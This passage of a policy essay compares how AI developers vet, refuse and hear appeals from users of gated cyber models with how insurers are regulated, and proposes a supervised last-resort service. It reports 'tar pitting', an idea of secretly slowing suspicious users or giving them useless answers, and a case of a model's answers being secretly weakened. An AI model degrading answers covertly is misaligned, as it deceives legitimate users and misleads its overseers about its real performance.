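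The design of the list also determines whether the FCRA applies. If one developer tells another about its own dealings with a user, the exception for first-hand information probably covers the message. If a central body collects such reports and supplies them to all members, it may count as a consumer reporting agency, even if it is a non-profit cooperative. In that case it would need reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and refused applicants would get notices and a way to dispute their entries. In Europe, a list of suspected criminals could fall under GDPR Article 10, which allows private companies to process data about offences only where the law authorises it.

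A developer's existing promises to users may also limit what it can share with competitors. Anthropic tells users that it shares their identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires disclosure. Giving competitors a list of names and passport details would break that promise, and the FTC could treat that as deception. Including face scans could also breach the Illinois law.

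American life insurers have shared a database for more than a century through an organisation called MIB. It keeps coded records from earlier applications so that someone who discloses a heart condition to one insurer can't hide it from the next. MIB operates as a consumer reporting agency, so people can see and dispute their files. Its rules also forbid members from refusing an applicant solely because of an MIB record, and require them to treat the record as a reason to investigate. If AI developers shared a list of refused users under similar rules, they would still learn about each other's refusals, and one company's false positive would be less likely to shut an honest researcher out of every model.

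## Who should set the rules and hear appeals

AI developers write their own access rules, apply them and decide complaints. They have some good arguments for doing so: they learn what a model can do before anyone else, hold the logs that reveal misuse, and can change a safeguard within days.

Critics object to a private company deciding alone who may use a powerful AI model. When Anthropic chose the organisations that would get Mythos Preview early, it also chose whose systems would get a head start in defending against similar models. Tech Policy Press complained that groups working on AI accountability were "not at the table", although large-scale attacks could affect elections and jobs as well as computer systems.

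### Refusals, bans and appeals today

OpenAI may let someone who fails Daybreak's identity check try again, but its support staff cannot override or explain the result. When a user instead loses approval over account security or a change of plan, the company sends a notice identifying the problem to fix before reapplying. OpenAI says businesses that temporarily lose API access to the cyber models can appeal to support before the seven-day limit ends.

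Under its verification rules, Anthropic will look into a failed identity check if someone has used up their attempts. In its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic recommends this mainly for people with stronger evidence or changed circumstances.

An applicant who sent the wrong document can correct the mistake by reapplying, but one whose documents were good all along needs an appeal, in which a different person checks the decision.

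Anthropic offers an appeal form for banned accounts, and members of an organisation it has put on hold can request a review. The company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. A late reply is of little use to a tester with a two-week contract or a hospital under attack.

Anthropic also publishes the results of these appeals, for late 2025 and early 2026:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
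|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals tripled. Either Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers got better at recognising mistakes. If everyone banned in early 2026 had as strong a case as those who appealed, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably far lower, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. The figures cover bans of every kind, so they can't show how often Anthropic wrongly refuses or removes people in its cyber tiers.

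The company handles all of these appeals itself. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take some disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions aren't binding. Anthropic reports under that law for certain features of Claude.ai, but the law probably doesn't cover a decision to refuse someone an access tier.

### How far secrecy is justified

Developers' main reason for secrecy is that explanations help attackers avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, adds in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that even an open refusal may push attackers to vary their methods, making misuse harder to see. It describes an experimental alternative, *tar pitting*, in which the system secretly slows a suspicious user down or gives them useless answers. The Forum accepts that this could severely mislead a legitimate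 user.

When Anthropic stopped secretly weakening Fable 5's answers about AI development, it also promised API customers a reason for every refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It kept the restriction, so it evidently thought the safeguard could work without secrecy, though it might decide differently about biological weapons.

How much to explain depends on the harm at stake. In the earlier example of a million users, the score flagged about 1,100 harmless people for each attacker. Suppose an explanation saves each harmless person $50 of wasted effort, or $55,000 per attacker. If the attacker would do $1 million of damage, explaining is worthwhile when it raises the attacker's chance of success by less than 5.5 percentage points. For $1 billion of damage, the increase must be less than about 1 in 18,000.

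An attacker gains little from an explanation that a passport has expired or a client reference is too old, especially when the developer already publishes its requirements, as Anthropic does. A general reason, such as repeated requests for exploits without evidence of permission, reveals somewhat more. The exact message or threshold that triggered a flag would help an attacker most, so developers have the best case for withholding it.

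Even a good case for withholding the reasons for a decision doesn't justify refusing to review it, because a reviewer can read the whole file, correct a mistake and tell the applicant only the result.

California's insurance privacy law makes a similar distinction. An insurer that refuses someone cover must give its reasons or offer to provide them. It can withhold certain details from the applicant if it reasonably suspects fraud or another crime, but the evidence for that suspicion must be available to the state's insurance commissioner.

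### How regulators limit insurers

In most American states, car and home insurers have to file their rates with a regulator. Some states must approve the rates before insurers use them, while others review them after insurers start charging them. By law, rates usually must not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". In the town of 1,000 drivers, charging each reckless driver $4,000 would probably be excessive, since their expected loss is $2,000. Charging each careful driver $400 would be inadequate because it wouldn't cover their expected loss of $500. Charging two equally careful drivers $600 and $900 would be unfairly discriminatory.

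States also bar insurers from using some factors, even ones that predict losses. For example, California doesn't let car insurers use credit scores or sex to set rates. Members of the public there can challenge a proposed rate, and the insurer may have to pay the costs of a challenger who makes a substantial contribution to the decision.

Actuaries also have professional rules. The 2005 version of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, from the US Actuarial Standards Board, requires them to show that a characteristic used to classify people is related to expected outcomes. They don't have to prove that it causes those outcomes, and they can draw on expert opinion as well as statistics. The people who write access rules at AI companies have no equivalent standard, but a developer could meet many of the requirements of a similar one by recording why its experts think that, say, a client contract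 indicates honest use.

Insurers also have to notify people of adverse decisions. Many states require an insurer that charges someone more because of their credit history to list up to four main reasons. That gives the customer something to correct or dispute without revealing the whole formula.

### Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms

Colorado has tried to extend this kind of oversight to algorithms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) forbids insurers from using outside data or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. Insurers must test for discrimination, disclose their data sources to the insurance commissioner and explain how they use them. The law treats these disclosures as trade secrets, but the commissioner can use them in enforcement and publish the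 data in aggregated or de-identified form.

ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) points out that Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination departs from the traditional one. Prices must match expected losses, and the data must not disadvantage a protected group more than the data's "reasonable correlation" with losses can justify. For the credit scores that the FTC studied, for example, a regulator would have to decide whether only the small proxy effect was unreasonable, or also part of the much larger racial difference that remained after removing that effect.

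Colorado's testing rules were supposed to make such questions measurable. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (2023) would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity, then test approvals, premiums and the variables in their models. The state had still not adopted any testing rule by June 2026. The division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in two annual reports, but expected descriptions in later ones. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the June 2026 version also excuses car and health insurers, and stays in effect until the state adopts testing rules.

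A separate regulation on how insurers manage their models is in force. It originally covered only life insurers, as Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, explain. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to car and health insurers. They need:

- oversight by the board or one of its committees
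- an up-to-date inventory of every model and outside data source, with the reasons for any material change
- monitoring of whether each model still performs well as conditions change
- a complaints process that gives people the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision.

An insurer remains responsible for meeting these requirements even when a vendor supplies the model. An officer must sign a report every year, or the insurer must submit a plan for correcting its failures. The framework tests only for racial discrimination, although the 2021 law covers many more traits.

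Legislation could set minimum procedures while developers went on deciding which capabilities to gate. A statute that listed the capabilities to restrict would soon be out of date, because open-weight models can match a gated capability within months. Developers can also cite Colorado as evidence that regulators are too slow, since the state hadn't settled how to test a life insurer's model nearly five years after the governor signed the law. But Colorado's requirements that life insurers give reasons, record changes and hear complaints came into force in a little over two years, and such duties don't depend on the latest model.

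Other states are still adding requirements. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports a plan that would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by their AI systems.

### Four ways to decide access

Developers' discretion is one of at least four possible arrangements:

| | Who bears the cost of error | Independent researchers | Data pooled |
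|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide | Refused users and victims, plus the developer if a court holds it liable | Can try each developer, usually for a lower tier | None, though each developer collects its own file |
| Institutions vouch for users | Refused users and victims, plus the institution, which can lose access | Need a sponsor | Names and purposes, and perhaps lists of excluded users |
| One independent verifier | Refused users and victims, plus the verifier if its contracts make it liable | Apply once, but get no second opinion | Identity documents and credentials of every applicant |
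| Government licences | Refused users and victims, since officials are rarely liable | Can qualify alone if the rules allow it, though foreigners may not | A register of users, probably with background checks |

If each developer decides who gets access, applicants' personal data isn't pooled in one place, but a researcher who wants to use three models has to give documents to three companies. Developers also have a reason to be too strict, because refusing an honest applicant loses them only a subscription, while approving an attacker could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Competition for customers, though, gives them a reason to be more lenient.

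Vouching, as in the "Know Your Scientist" design, puts the decision closer to people who know the applicant. A researcher whose university won't endorse a project may be able to appeal through its grievance procedure, but an outsider looking for a sponsor has nobody to appeal to, because the university never owed them a decision.

An independent verifier would reduce repeated paperwork, but its mistakes would follow applicants everywhere. In the earlier example, three developers each approved 10% of attackers and refused 20% of honest applicants. A single verifier with the same error rates could also hear appeals. Suppose everyone it refuses appeals, and the appeal reverses three-quarters of the wrongful refusals but also admits a tenth of the attackers it hears:

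| | Attackers who get access somewhere | Honest applicants whom everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers with unrelated errors | 27% | Less than 1% |
| One verifier | 10% | 20% |
| One verifier with appeals | 19% | 5% |

However, if the verifier approved an attacker, the attacker would get all three models instead of perhaps only one. If several verifiers competed, applicants would again search for a lenient one, as buyers of anonymous shell companies do.

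The verifier could limit the damage from its mistakes by reporting only approvals. A developer would then not know whether an unapproved applicant had failed the verifier's check or never applied. The developer could also run its own check, which would preserve a second opinion and reduce the antitrust risk of every company following one list.

Government licensing offers clearer public authority, but the United States' first attempt at controlling access had few of the usual safeguards. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, but in June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, saying it could not otherwise comply in time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

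In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, objects that the government published no threshold or technical finding and offered no way to contest the order. He would require a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to challenge the decision and independent checks. His Firefox team had used Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs, so he has an interest in keeping such models available, but his complaint about procedure doesn't depend on whether the models were safe. Anthropic and the White House adviser David Sacks gave conflicting accounts of what led to the order, and there was no public evidence to settle the matter. The government issued the order under export-control law, which exempts most decisions from ordinary court review.

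Newsday (2026) reported that OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. When a company and a government share control in this way, a refused customer may have no clear place to appeal.

A licensing system can include appeals. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a scientist whom the US government bars from handling dangerous pathogens can appeal in writing. A similar system for AI would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions, and rules for foreign applicants. A tester in Nairobi might need permission from an American agency that has little reason to help and answers to a government the tester can't vote for.

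### A last resort for people everyone refuses

For customers whom every ordinary insurer turns away, regulators have a partial answer called a *residual market*, which provides cover of last resort by assigning them to insurers or through a common pool. States created many of the residual markets for property, known as FAIR plans, after riots in the 1960s led insurers to withdraw from inner cities. Cover is often limited and expensive, and even a residual market may refuse unlicensed drivers or buildings in dangerous condition.

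Other customers usually pay part of the cost. Suppose every insurer in the town refuses the 200 reckless drivers, and a pool charges them $1,500 each for coverage. Their expected losses are $2,000 each, so the pool loses $100,000 a year before expenses. If the insurers pass this on to the 800 careful drivers, each pays another $125.

A residual market for motor insurance also protects strangers, because reckless drivers might otherwise drive uninsured and be unable to pay the people they injure. Giving an attacker an exploit protects no one in this way. An AI equivalent should therefore help a refused researcher finish legitimate work without providing the full capability.

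One proposal is to let a researcher refused by at least two developers submit a task and the code to a supervised service on one developer's own systems. No developer appears to offer such a service. The model would work in an isolated environment, and a reviewer would release only a patch or a report, keeping any exploit the model wrote to test the patch inside that environment. If the software belonged to someone else, the service would send the results to the software's maintainer instead of the researcher.

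The closest precedent for a last-resort service is Anthropic's rule that a security firm's staff must review the model's work before a client receives it. With such a service, the developer would do the review instead, so an applicant wouldn't need to find or pay a security firm.

If a review took half an hour and cost $50, the service could review 20 tasks for $1,000, the benefit that the earlier examples assumed for an honest user. Developers could split the cost in proportion to their revenue, as insurers often split the losses of a residual market by market share. Someone outside the company that first refused the applicant should decide who qualifies, or the service would repeat that company's mistakes.

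A supervised service would also need a way back to ordinary access. A Colorado regulation requires insurers and the state's FAIR plan to publish which wildfire precautions may earn a discount, or to state that they offer none (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). The service could likewise publish how many successful tasks would count towards a normal tier. California's insurance privacy law offers another precedent, since it bars insurers from refusing someone merely because they once used a residual market.

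Supervision wouldn't suit everyone. A tester who can't share a client's code would still have no access, and a reviewer might miss a harmful change hidden in a patch. An attacker could submit stolen code, so the service would need proof that the applicant controlled any private software. Supervision would be hardest to offer in biology, where a written laboratory protocol may itself be the dangerous product. There, the service might have to refuse the task or only check a researcher's own plan for errors.
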